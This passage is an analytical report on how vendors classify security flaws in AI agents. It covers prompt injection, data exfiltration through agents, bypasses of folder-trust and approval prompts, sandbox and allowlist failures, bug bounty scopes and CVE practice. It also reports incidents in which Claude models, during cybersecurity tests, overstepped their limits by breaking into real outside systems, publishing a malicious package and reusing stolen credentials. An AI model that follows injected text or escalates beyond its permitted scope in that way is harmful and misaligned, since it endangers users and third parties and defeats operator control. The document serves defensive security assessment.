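Both OpenClaw's makers and its critics can call this a vulnerability. An outsider caused the action, and before the attack that outsider could only show someone a link. The attack defeated gateway authentication, the first control in OpenClaw's own list of boundaries, and it didn't require prompt injection. It let the attacker run shell commands, which every OpenClaw operator can do by design. The repair made the token harder to steal but left that ability in place.

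*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), which examines OpenClaw and similar agents, assumes that pairing is secure, because an attacker who impersonated a trusted party would defeat every control that comes after it. The stolen token had much the same effect. It let an attacker act as an operator, and an operator may switch the sandbox off, so even operators who had set one up lost its protection.

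Other early attacks on OpenClaw are harder to classify. MITRE (2026) reviewed four of them in February, including the stolen token. In another, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet, read credentials from a configuration file and got full control of the agent's container. MITRE groups such cases as abuses of trust, configuration and autonomy that turn "features" into attack routes. That grouping suits a catalogue of attackers' techniques, but an assessor has to separate the cases. The deployment is at fault if the operator opened the interface without authentication, whereas the vendor is responsible for an unsafe default if the product came that way. OpenClaw now documents that its container images accept outside connections by default and tells operators to add authentication, so two identical exposed interfaces could get different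 verdicts depending on how each operator installed the software.

### Customers who do not trust each other

A company that wants to offer OpenClaw to many customers cannot put them on one gateway. OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* calls for a complete, separate copy for each customer, called a cell, with its own container, stored data, credentials and network. An experimental tool named Fleet sets up the cells. It removes special operating-system privileges from the containers, limits their memory and processor use, and stops them from connecting directly to each other. It does not restrict their outside connections, so a customer's own agent could still send that customer's data to a stranger.

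Under this arrangement, it is a vulnerability if an agent in one cell can read a conversation in another, because that breaks the separation the cells exist to provide, even though the same request between two users of one gateway is a documented feature.

Cells do not protect customers from the host. A host administrator can read a cell's data, see its tokens or enter the container, and OpenClaw lists resistance to a compromised host as a "non-goal". It recommends separate virtual or physical machines, with separate administrators, for customers who do not trust the same host operator.

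*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) makes the opposite assumption, that the adversary controls the cloud infrastructure. Its design keeps an agent's data confidential from both the cloud operator and other customers. It relies on confidential computing hardware, processors that shield a running program from the machine's owner, and on a small trusted program that starts the agents and controls their contact with the outside. An administrator's ability to read a customer's transcript would be a breach of this design, but it is a stated assumption for OpenClaw's cells. A customer with trade secrets would want to know which arrangement a provider uses. That concern is legitimate, but an assessor would be wrong to report the administrator's access as a vulnerability in OpenClaw.

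### Pipelines that read strangers' contributions

Many public software projects run an agent in their build pipeline to review proposed changes or sort bug reports. The maintainers write its task in a settings file in advance, but any contributor can then trigger it.

When a person is at the keyboard, an agent can stop and ask before it does something unusual. In a pipeline nobody is there to answer, so the software has to apply a decision that someone made before the stranger's text existed. The stranger can also choose when to start the agent and can try again with different wording. The credentials belong to the project, so a theft can affect everyone who uses its software. Goel adds that a pipeline can amplify an agent's powers, because even an agent in a tight sandbox may be able to trigger other automated jobs, and those may hold production credentials and permission to deploy software.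 An assessor therefore has to trace what the agent can trigger as well as what it can do directly.

GitHub's *Gemini CLI* (2026), an advisory from April, reports that older versions of Google's coding agent automatically trusted the folder they were working in when run in a pipeline, and loaded settings from it. In interactive use, a person had to declare the folder trusted first. If the pipeline reviews strangers' changes, a stranger may have written those settings. CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-12537, states that an attacker with no privileges could run code on the host before the sandbox had started. Google scored the vulnerability 10.0, the maximum, though INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists a 7.8 under an older version of the scoring system.

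The second fault was in the mode where Gemini CLI approves tool calls automatically. Users could list the shell commands they wanted to allow, but in this mode the software ignored which commands they had listed, so allowing one harmless command allowed any command. Google had recommended a strict list for pipelines that sort bug reports from the public. Maintainers who followed that advice in this mode had less protection than they thought, and an injected instruction could lead to code execution.

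Google fixed both faults in version 0.39.1 and warned that the change would break some existing pipelines. Google says maintainers who review only trusted collaborators' changes can set a variable that declares the folder trusted, while those who accept strangers' changes should harden the pipeline before setting it. The variable records the maintainers' decision to trust the folder but adds no protection, so an assessor who finds it switched on still has to check whether they hardened the pipeline.

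The Claude Code finding was narrower. According to CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-54316, Anthropic had approved all of Hugging Face's website in advance for the agent's web-fetching tool, although anyone can publish on that site. Requests to it skipped the permission prompt and the user's own list of allowed tools, so an attacker who got text into the agent's context could use them to send out files or command output. The flaw has a score of 6.0, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163. The record does not limit the flaw to pipelines, but the failure of the allowed-tools list matters most there, because no person is present to approve requests and the list has to restrict them instead.

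The Gemini CLI attack in the CVE record needed only a settings file, whereas the Claude Code attack worked only if the model followed the injected text. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, accordingly judged that attackers could automate the Gemini CLI attack and that its technical impact was total, but that the Claude Code attack could not be automated and its impact was partial. The Claude Code flaw still received a CVE number because it let requests past two controls that users had reason to rely on.

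### Where the model belongs

A list of trusted people omits the language model, which decides what to do with their requests. Researchers who write threat models for agents disagree about how much to trust it.

Goel assumes that agents are "benign but fallible": they follow their training and instructions, but they make mistakes and outsiders can influence them. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, calls the agent "partially trusted", which in practice is close to Goel's view. The agent isn't hostile by design, but it may do damage because it is over-eager, invents a file path, misreads an ambiguous request or obeys an injected one. Yang therefore puts a trusted program between the agent and its tools to examine each action and allow it, warn about it, block it or send it for review. The program gave the right verdict in 95 per cent of Yang's own 300 test scenarios. That is useful against accidents,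 Yang's main concern, but an attacker can look for the cases it gets wrong. Yang does not offer the system as a replacement for a sandbox.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* does not trust the model at all. Its threat model compares a language model to a computer user who may fall for a phishing email. A good operating system stays secure when a user does something foolish, and an agent's controls must likewise hold even when an attacker has full command of the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) reaches the same position by comparing the model to an ordinary process, which operating systems also don't trust, and argues that the surrounding system should enforce the rules that matter.

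*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) in the trusted computing base, meaning the components whose compromise would undermine the whole system. It also treats the model's output as untrusted code that other software must check before running. These positions are compatible because an attacker who could alter the weights would control the agent, but a model with intact weights can still follow a stranger's instruction. The same limit applies to the cloud design that treats its host as untrusted. That design verifies that a model is the one the developer chose before letting it influence anything, but the check gives little information about what the model will do with a hostile email.

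*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, by nccdavid (2024) of the security company NCC Group, gives the strictest advice. It recommends treating language models as potential threat actors and denying them any asset that one would not give an attacker. This is excellent advice for a pipeline, because maintainers can usually do without a powerful credential in a job that reads strangers' text. It is close to unworkable on a developer's own machine. The developer wants help with private source code, which an attacker should not have, so the rule would forbid the product's main use whenever the agent also read anything from outside. Models have become much harder for attackers to steer since 2024. Their lower failure rates weaken, but do not refute, nccdavid's argument that nobody can rely on a probabilistic system to restrain itself.

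These positions lead to different verdicts on the same attack. Suppose instructions in a bug report cause a model to read a token. If the vendor relied on the model to refuse, a control has failed. If the vendor treated the model as untrusted, the model's compliance was expected and does not count as a control failure, so the assessor moves on to the sandbox, the list of allowed commands or the approval prompt. These other controls matter more when the vendor does not trust the model.

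OpenClaw ranks its defences as identity first, scope next and model last, and tells operators to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to limit the damage. It also closes reports of prompt injection unless the injection bypasses another control. But by default the model can run commands on the host without approval, so a manipulated model can reach whatever the account can reach. The identity checks keep strangers from messaging the agent, but they don't stop a stranger from putting instructions in a web page that the owner asks it to summarise. Operators can add a sandbox or restrict the tools, but a vendor that expects manipulation would have good reason to set those limits by default.

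Harm can occur without an attacker. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public Python package repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Nobody had injected an instruction, and Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the exercise they had been set. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that its surroundings were real. Anthropic blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that their targets were real. When researchers edited the record to make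 it more obvious that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. "Benign but fallible" understates that behaviour. A threat model that lists only hostile outsiders would miss it. Distrusting the model as well would have meant isolating it whatever its reasons, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

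### Dangerous combinations

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content that makes the agent fetch the data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, even if the model does everything the attacker asks. Willison thinks outside communication is generally the easiest to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting released in June 2026, takes this approach. It limits ChatGPT's outgoing requests but is not designed to keep injected text out.

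Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes deleting a database, even if no data leaves the system. Meta's example is an assistant that manages someone's email and so has all three properties. Its developer could let it read messages only from trusted senders, deny it access to the real inbox, or have a person approve what it sends. An agent that needs all three properties at once should not run unsupervised. But an agent can change which properties it has partway through a task. For example, it could research on the open web first, then gain access to internal systems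 only after its outside communication has been permanently switched off.

A pipeline that sorts public bug reports cannot avoid the first property. The maintainers can still give the agent a token that can only add labels, or have it write its suggestion to a file that a simple program checks. They can require a person's approval only if they are willing to make the pipeline wait for it.

Both tests identify deployments that would be worth attacking, rather than vulnerabilities. A developer's laptop agent that reads private code, browses the web and runs shell commands fails both as soon as it is installed, even if nobody has made a mistake or attacked it. Passing doesn't guarantee safety either. Meta warns that its rule does not cover an agent's own errors or excessive privileges, and the result depends heavily on what the developer counts as sensitive.

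It is also hard to be sure that a property has really been removed. The Claude Code flaw was one such gap, because the product limited where the agent could send requests but had approved a site where anyone could publish. Willison has collected other examples. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, allowed outgoing traffic only to approved domains, but researchers found that one of them, owned by Anthropic, could receive stolen files. Salesforce's list for its Agentforce product still included an expired domain, which researchers bought.

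Meta falls back on human approval but acknowledges that people may confirm a warning without reading it. Anthropic measured how often this happens in a study that Willison described in August 2026. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides which actions to allow, would have blocked 89 per cent. Given these figures, a pipeline without a human reviewer may lose less protection than its maintainers fear, provided that something better than automatic approval replaces the reviewer.

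Meta intended its rule to apply only until models could reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, and Anthropic's results suggest that this may be getting closer. Trajectory Labs, a company commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 injection attempts against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent, and these attempts were not fully independent because they repeated 72 scenarios. That rate may be high enough for an attacker who can file many bug reports. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose test instructions tell the agent to run a second malicious package. Such instructions look like an ordinary part of the job. Willison looked for ways to run agents without access to data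 or tools that could do harm.

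## Is prompt injection alone a vulnerability?

Suppose a researcher repeats the stranger's attack on a test machine and sends the agent's vendor a recording. In it, a sentence planted in a bug report makes the agent use the permissions it already has to read a credential and send it to an outside server. The machine's owner had let the agent run commands without asking for approval and had not set up a sandbox, so the attack did not have to bypass either control.

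OpenClaw would close this report without action. A similar attack on one of Microsoft's own assistants would be a critical vulnerability under the company's published criteria. Google has listed such attacks on its coding editor, Antigravity, as known issues that earn no reward. OpenAI invites reports of them through a programme for problems that may not be vulnerabilities.

### Injection-only reports to OpenClaw

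OpenClaw closes reports of "prompt-injection-only chains" unless the chain bypasses a policy, authentication or the sandbox. A chain is the steps that lead from the planted text to the harm. The size of the harm doesn't matter, so a chain that ends in a stolen password is treated the same as one that ends in a silly message.

The rule follows from OpenClaw's low trust in the model. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* states that the model or agent "is not a trusted principal", so the developers already assume that somebody can manipulate it, and they learn nothing new from a report that somebody did.

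OpenClaw has narrowed the wording of its prompt injection exclusion. An older copy of the policy describes injection-only chains as a common false positive and adds in brackets that "prompt injection is out of scope", but its list of exclusions covers only injection attacks that bypass no boundary. A researcher who read only the bracketed remark could reasonably have decided not to report an injection that escaped the sandbox. The current trust model omits the remark and keeps the narrower rule, which is easier to defend because a sandbox escape is a vulnerability whether a person or a manipulated model carries it out.

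It is still unclear whether bypassing an approval prompt counts as a vulnerability. The older policy lists approval prompts as security boundaries, but a few paragraphs later it describes them as guardrails against accidental commands. The current rule does not include approval prompts in its list of bypasses that keep a report open, though a researcher could argue that the term "policy" covers them.

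OpenClaw also has a trust page, which says that "Nothing is out of scope" and lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the risks it covers. The quoted statement introduces a list of components that OpenClaw's security programme will examine, such as the mobile apps and the marketplace for add-ons, and a project can study injection as a risk while still declining individual reports of it. The trust page does conflict with the trust model over whether the agent asks before running commands by default. According to the trust page, the agent refuses commands that are not on an approved list and asks the user about them, whereas under the trust model it runs commands on the host without asking. A researcher who relied on the trust page would report an injected command that ran without the user being asked as a failed control, and OpenClaw would close the report as documented behaviour.

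### The configuration advisory

OpenClaw accepts some reports of attacks that begin with a manipulated model. It rated one such flaw high severity, as described in the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, May 2026).

The agent has a tool that can change the gateway's configuration. Only the operator should change some settings, so the developers wrote a list of those the model must not touch. As they added settings to the product, they did not keep the list up to date. A model under an attacker's influence could change settings that governed command execution, network connections, credential forwarding and the operator's policy controls, and the changes survived a restart.

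As in the reports that OpenClaw closes, injected text could cause the model to make a tool call that the software would accept. But here OpenClaw had committed to keeping certain settings off limits to the model. The advisory describes the guard as an explicit boundary between model and operator, and it kept its high rating even though only the owner's agent could use the tool.

Chen's hatchway test gives a less certain answer. On a default installation, a manipulated model could already run shell commands on the host, so it could presumably have edited the configuration directly, since it is an ordinary file. The flaw helped attackers most against operators who had removed shell access but kept the configuration tool. These operators had taken a reasonable precaution, but the guard did not protect them.

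The fix, in version 2026.4.23, replaced OpenClaw's list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones, mostly concerning prompts and the choice of model. The software now rejects changes by the model to any other setting, including newly added ones, until somebody permits them. This fix did not make the model any harder to fool.

### Microsoft's bug bar

Microsoft publishes a severity classification for AI systems, often called its bug bar, which its security staff use to sort reports. The criteria depend mainly on the victim. Prompt injection falls under "inference manipulation", which covers attacks that change a model's response without changing the model. This category also includes input perturbation, in which an attacker alters a valid input to produce a wrong answer, such as changing an image so that a classifier mislabels it.

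Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability when it has "a specific security impact". It rates the injection critical if an attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on another user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click something, the rating is important, one step lower. Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is. It does not count extracting the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, as a vulnerability, and it assesses offensive or false content separately, without a severity rating.

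By these criteria, the stranger took another user's data by stealing the maintainer's credential. The maintainer had asked the agent to fix the bug but never approved the theft, so the attack arguably needed no interaction. The criteria don't require the attacker to break out of a sandbox or bypass a login. However, Microsoft wrote them for its own products, and many of the assistants it sells run on servers it controls.

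Microsoft's current rules are stricter in some respects than its original ones. In 2023, its *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* said that the ability to inject a prompt is "not in itself a vulnerability". An injection counted as one if it substantially changed the model's behaviour, such as by making it perform a completely different task. Microsoft already excluded attacks that affected only the attacker. The current definition also requires a security impact. Microsoft listed system prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability in 2023, but now says that it is not one.

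Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer versions of the assistant, likewise excludes injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. The top award is $8,000 for inference manipulation and $30,000 for code injection. A report that fits several categories earns the highest of their awards, so an injection that discloses information could earn up to $12,000. Microsoft may also refuse to pay for categories of vulnerability for which it is already investigating broad mitigations. Read broadly, that clause could exclude many prompt injections, even those rated serious under the bug bar.

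### Russell's four reports

A dispute in January 2026 tested these rules. John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, said he had found four vulnerabilities in Copilot, but Microsoft declined to treat any of them as vulnerabilities. According to the security company TecnetOne, Russell used direct and indirect prompt injection to expose the system prompt, got around a restriction on the file types users may upload, and ran commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

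Microsoft replied that the effects stayed within the user's own session and gave no unauthorised access to data or extra privileges. Russell pointed out that Anthropic's Claude refused inputs that Copilot had accepted. He argued that Copilot accepted them because Microsoft had validated its inputs less well, not because of an unavoidable limit of language models.

Russell's comparison is good evidence that Microsoft could do better, but it doesn't answer Microsoft's objection that there was no victim, which would hold even if the problem were easy to fix. The commands are the clearest example, because the environment is meant to run the user's code, and the user would have had to escape from it to gain anything. OpenAI took the same view in its 2024 bounty rules, which called code execution inside ChatGPT's sandbox "an intended product feature" and asked researchers who thought they had escaped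 to prove it.

Exposure of the system prompt is harder to classify. According to TecnetOne, OWASP's project on generative AI does not consider it a vulnerability in itself, but sees a risk if the prompt contains sensitive data or if the developer relies on it to enforce security. If someone can recover a password from a system prompt, storing the password there was a real flaw.

Russell's best case was the upload restriction. By Christey and Harris's reasoning, a filter is evidence of a policy, even an unwritten one, and Russell bypassed the filter. Whether the bypass is a vulnerability depends on what the filter was for. If it protected Microsoft's servers or other customers from dangerous files, bypassing it could be serious. If it only kept users from giving Copilot files it handles badly, bypassing it just made Copilot slightly more versatile for them. Microsoft's account of the impact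 supports the second reading, and Russell's reports, as TecnetOne describes them, showed no harm to anyone else.

### Antigravity's known issues

An early 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguished vulnerabilities from "abuse risks", which it defined as product features that can cause unexpected damage when somebody uses them in an unexpected way. A vulnerability requires a fix, but an abuse risk is often inherent in the feature, so Google would keep the feature and add protections around it. Google still paid for reports of abuse risks. Prompt injections were in scope if the victim could not see them and they changed the victim's account or assets, but Google paid nothing to people who persuaded a model to misbehave in their own session.

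In October 2025 Google moved these cases into a bounty programme dedicated to AI. It had already paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports, according to its *How we're securing the AI frontier*. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes two of the attacks Google wanted reported: an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that summarises a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

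Google released Antigravity on 18 November 2025, and within days researchers were reporting attacks much like the email example. Google had built the editor on code licensed from another product, Windsurf. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger wrote that Antigravity had inherited flaws he reported to Windsurf in May. By default, the model decided which commands were safe to run without the user's approval, and Rehberger got it to run a remote script. Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both tended to refuse the obviously malicious versions, but Rehberger found ways around the refusals and thinks they cannot serve as a security boundary.

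Google acknowledged on a page of known issues that injected text could make its Antigravity agent leak data or run commands. Google wrote that the agent was cautious about accessing sensitive files but that "there's no enforcement". Willison (2025) noted in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* that the listing made reports of either problem ineligible for a reward and that Google was working on fixes.

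Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) describes how Google applied the listing. On 19 November, Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, reported that a malicious project could make the agent change Antigravity's global settings. The attacker's code would then run at every later launch, even after the user reinstalled the program. Two days later, Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", saying it already knew about the issue. Mindgard objected, and Google reopened the report the same day. On 25 November, Google widened its description of the data-leak issue to cover other routes without telling Mindgard, and Mindgard published its finding. Google then passed the finding to the product team, initially judging it not severe enough for a reward.

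Google's first reply gave two inconsistent reasons, that the behaviour was a known fault it planned to fix and that the behaviour was intended. If Google intended the behaviour, it had nothing to fix. Antigravity's users would have drawn different conclusions from each reason, because waiting makes sense only if a fix is coming.

Mindgard argued that its finding was not prompt injection, because Antigravity is designed to obey the rules file that a project supplies. That is hard to accept, since the attacker wrote the file and the agent followed it. Mindgard's better argument was that the attack worked even when Antigravity was set to keep the agent from touching files outside the project. It also worked with automatic command execution switched off, a case in which Google's page invited researchers to file a report. Because a control had failed, the finding would have had a good claim to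 attention even under OpenClaw's rule.

Google's listing, as copied by Mindgard, also left out Antigravity's browser agent. Willison thought the listing covered attacks through that agent. One of the attacks in his post, found by the security company PromptArmor, used the browser agent to send out stolen credentials. According to Mindgard's copy, that attack was not a known issue. If Willison, who follows the subject closely, could misread the scope, ordinary users had little chance of working out which attacks Google had acknowledged.

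The accounts by Willison, Rehberger and Mindgard all date from late 2025, when Google had promised fixes but not yet delivered them. Anyone assessing Antigravity today has to test the installed version, because an issue's presence on the list doesn't show whether Google has fixed it. CyberScoop reported that Google patched a later flaw in Antigravity's Secure Mode and rewarded its discovery.

### OpenAI's separate channel

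OpenAI used to exclude most model misbehaviour from its bug bounty programme. In its 2024 rules, it explained that such problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and directed researchers to a feedback form. It made an exception for problems with verifiable effects on the security of a service.

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for risks that may not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The programme accepts reports of third-party prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent and make it leak sensitive information or take a harmful action, provided the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks, in which users get a model to bypass its own restrictions, remain out of scope. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists Codex and the Atlas browser among the products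 covered and puts the top reward at $7,500.

The 50 per cent threshold spares OpenAI's staff from chasing attacks that they cannot reproduce. But as models get harder to steer, fewer attacks will reach it, and some that fall short would still be useful to an attacker who can send the same text to thousands of people.

| Vendor | An injection that uses only the agent's existing powers | What changes the answer |
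|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Closed without action | Bypassing a policy, authentication or the sandbox |
| Microsoft | A vulnerability if it takes another user's data or uses another user's authority | Effects that reach only the attacker |
| Google, for Antigravity in November 2025 | A known issue, with no reward | For command execution, having automatic execution switched off |
| OpenAI | Eligible for a safety reward, whether or not it is a vulnerability | Working less than half the time |

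### Why hosted assistants get CVE numbers

Microsoft has assigned CVE numbers to attacks that begin with injected text. The best known is CVE-2025-32711, which Aim Security discovered and named EchoLeak. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and documents. An outsider could email instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot would retrieve the email, and the instructions could make it send confidential material to the outsider. The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft called the flaw "AI command injection", rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and fixed it on its own servers in 2025, so customers had nothing to install.

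In January 2026, Microsoft fixed an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that the security company Varonis had named Reprompt. Once the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own site, the attacker could start collecting data from the victim's Copilot session. In March, Microsoft patched CVE-2026-26144, a flaw in Excel that could make Copilot's agent mode send data out without any click. The underlying fault was cross-site scripting, a long-understood error in handling untrusted content.

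Hosting explains part of the difference from OpenClaw. Microsoft runs Copilot, so it can change a filter or close a route for leaking data for every customer at once. OpenClaw's developers can only publish a new version and rely on owners to install it, and they don't know which tools each owner has switched on.

The exposed data, which people also point to, can't be the whole explanation. In EchoLeak, an outsider could obtain a company's files, which crosses a boundary between two parties, but the stranger who takes a maintainer's credential crosses the same kind of boundary. Who built the path that the data took matters more. Microsoft decided what Copilot could read, which content it would trust and where its answers could send requests, and sold the result as safe for confidential work. On a laptop, the owner made many of those choices or accepted defaults that the vendor had documented.

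EchoLeak also involved more than prompt injection. It got past a classifier meant to catch injected instructions, a step that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy that restricted where images could come from. Microsoft could fix these controls without teaching the model to tell data from instructions. OpenClaw's rule might well have counted EchoLeak as a vulnerability too, as a policy bypass. The two vendors disagree most about attacks that encounter no security controls, which are more common on personal machines, where the owner may not have set up any.

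### One weakness, many attacks

Vendors who don't count prompt injection alone as a vulnerability argue that it is a property of every current model, so they can't patch it like a bug in one product. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke agents, including Claude for Chrome, in four different ways within ten days in July. Constantin traced all four attacks to the same flaw. Patches might stop those attacks without fixing the flaw.

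CVE records are also poorly suited to prompt injection. A record normally lists the affected versions and the version to install, as OpenClaw's configuration advisory did. But changing one word of a working injection may make it fail, and changing another may make it work again. Whether it works may also depend on the model, as it did when Nakibly and Babo replayed real attacks. Owners of an agent such as OpenClaw can switch models without changing the agent's version, so two people with identical software could need opposite advice. If every successful injection had its own record, users would mostly learn that agents can be fooled.

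The CWE catalogue is a better place for a weakness that so many products share. MITRE added CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", in 2024. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing that data from the developer's instructions. It includes direct and indirect injection, and MITRE classes it as a kind of command injection.

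That resemblance is a little misleading, because ordinary sentences have no special characters for a programmer to neutralise. CWE-1427 doesn't specify what counts as adequate neutralisation, how often a model may fail before a product has the weakness, or whether the model's maker, the agent's developer or the operator should act. It applies equally to a chatbot that can only embarrass its owner and to an agent that can run shell commands. For the configuration flaw, the advisory used CWE-862, missing authorisation, which is more informative because it identifies something the developers could repair.

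### What the exclusions cost

Without a CVE record, users lose a warning. Companies rely on these records to learn that software they run is dangerous, and many feed them into automatic scanners. Google listed Antigravity's issues on a website for bug hunters, where few customers would look. The editor's own dialog warned that files could lead the agent to leak or lose data, but Mindgard complained that this greatly understated the danger, which included running an attacker's code.

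When a vendor rules prompt injection out of scope, researchers lose a private way to report it. Deadbits' *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) describes an injection that triggered Antigravity's tools. Google replied that this was expected behaviour or a known issue and out of scope, so the researcher published the details. Publishing may have been the best way to warn people, but it also informed attackers before Google had finished its fixes.

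Broad exclusions can also lead staff to miss ordinary bugs. Busy staff who see the words "prompt injection" may close a report before they notice that a file restriction failed, as seems to have happened to Mindgard. To avoid a flood of machine-generated reports, OpenClaw asks researchers to show an impact on a documented boundary. That is reasonable for a project with no bounty budget, but it requires researchers to understand OpenClaw's trust model well enough to argue their case, and a correct report from someone who doesn't may be closed as invalid.

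These drawbacks are reasons to handle injection reports differently, but not to give each one a CVE number. OpenAI's second programme lets researchers report injections without settling whether they are vulnerabilities, but it does little to warn users. A vendor could warn them with one prominent notice per product that states what injected text can make the agent do under each setting, and reserve CVE numbers for controls that fail. Google came close to this when its known-issues page asked for reports of injected commands that ran with automatic execution off, which showed users the setting it was prepared to take responsibility for.

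## What if an approval or trust prompt fails?

Vendors that decline reports of prompt injection alone usually reconsider when the injection bypasses a control. A coding agent can have four kinds of control between a command the model proposes and the shell that runs it: a trust prompt for a folder, an approval prompt for a single action, a list of permitted or forbidden commands, and a sandbox. Whether a failure counts as a vulnerability depends on what the vendor has promised about the control that failed. Anthropic has ruled on many such failures in Claude Code, and most of its decisions follow a clear rule.

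### The controls before the shell

A project's files often include settings for the agent, so that everyone on a team works with the same tools. Some of these settings start programs. The folder-trust prompt appears when someone first starts the agent in a folder, and should keep the project's settings inactive until that person agrees. According to *TrustFall* (2026), the security company Adversa AI's report on four coding agents, Anthropic calls this prompt the security boundary for all of a project's configuration.

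In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent also asks before it edits a file or runs most commands. Anthropic has changed how it describes this control. In June 2026, it wrote in its documentation that the agent's writes were "strictly confined to the project scope", which created "a clear security boundary". By November, it had replaced this with the more modest statement that the "boundary is a permission prompt" and that a command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. An approved command that writes outside the project seems to contradict the June text but agrees with the November text, so an assessor needs the documentation for the version under test.

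Users can reduce the number of approval prompts by listing commands that the agent may always run or must never run. Anthropic promises less for these lists. A rule that forbids a command matches the command as written, and the documentation refers users to the sandbox if they need firm limits on network access.

The operating system enforces the sandbox, whatever the user clicked or the model tried to do. Anthropic's May 2026 engineering article *How we contain Claude across products* describes the goal of such isolation as "a hard boundary on what an agent can reach". But Claude Code's users have to switch the sandbox on, and by default the agent keeps running if the sandbox is unavailable. Anthropic offers a setting that makes it stop instead, for organisations that need the sandbox as a "security gate". Even with that setting, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each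 command, so a tired user can approve an exception.

### Code that ran before anyone agreed

Failures are easiest to classify when a project's code runs before the user answers the trust prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), a copy of Anthropic's advisory, attributes one such failure to a bug in Claude Code's startup dialog. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe how they found it at the security company Check Point. They put a harmless test command in a project's settings, and it opened a calculator while the prompt was still unanswered. They reported the flaw on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic had fixed it by 22 September. The flaw let a project's author run code on someone else's machine, breaking the separation the prompt was meant to provide.

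Donenfeld and Vanunu also found that Claude Code could send the user's API key, the credential through which model use is billed, to an address the project's author had chosen, before the user had answered the prompt. Nothing ran on the user's machine, but Anthropic published this as a CVE too, so the boundary evidently protects the user's credentials as well as the shell.

CVE-2026-33068 allowed a malicious project to suppress Claude Code's trust prompt. According to OSV's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026), Claude Code read its permission mode from the project's own settings before it decided whether to ask about trust. This could make it easier to run tools "without explicit user consent". Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.53. The advisory aptly classes it as reliance on untrusted input in a security decision.

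In CVE-2026-40068, the user had given approval, but for a different folder. Rapid7 explains that Claude Code read a file in the project to determine which folder the project belonged to, but did not validate the file's contents. An attacker could therefore make a project appear to be one the user had already trusted, if they knew or guessed the trusted folder's path. This requirement makes the attack harder, and OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) gives the vulnerability a score of 7.7.

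This boundary has been hard to maintain. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) records another case from November 2025, in which Claude Code's check on an installed package manager could run a project's code before the prompt. Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes further routes, which Anthropic had closed by 16 December. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported a finding by the security company Manifold that a startup fault Anthropic had removed the previous November had returned in a version from June. Anthropic fixed it again, but a second route still worked when Manifold retested on 1 September.

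The fault keeps coming back because an agent needs information about the project folder before it can be useful. At startup it runs ordinary developer tools to find out which files have changed, and those tools take instructions from files in the folder. Every such tool, including any added in a later version, has to wait until the user answers the trust prompt. Anthropic's engineers now advise other developers to treat opening a project like an incoming request from the internet.

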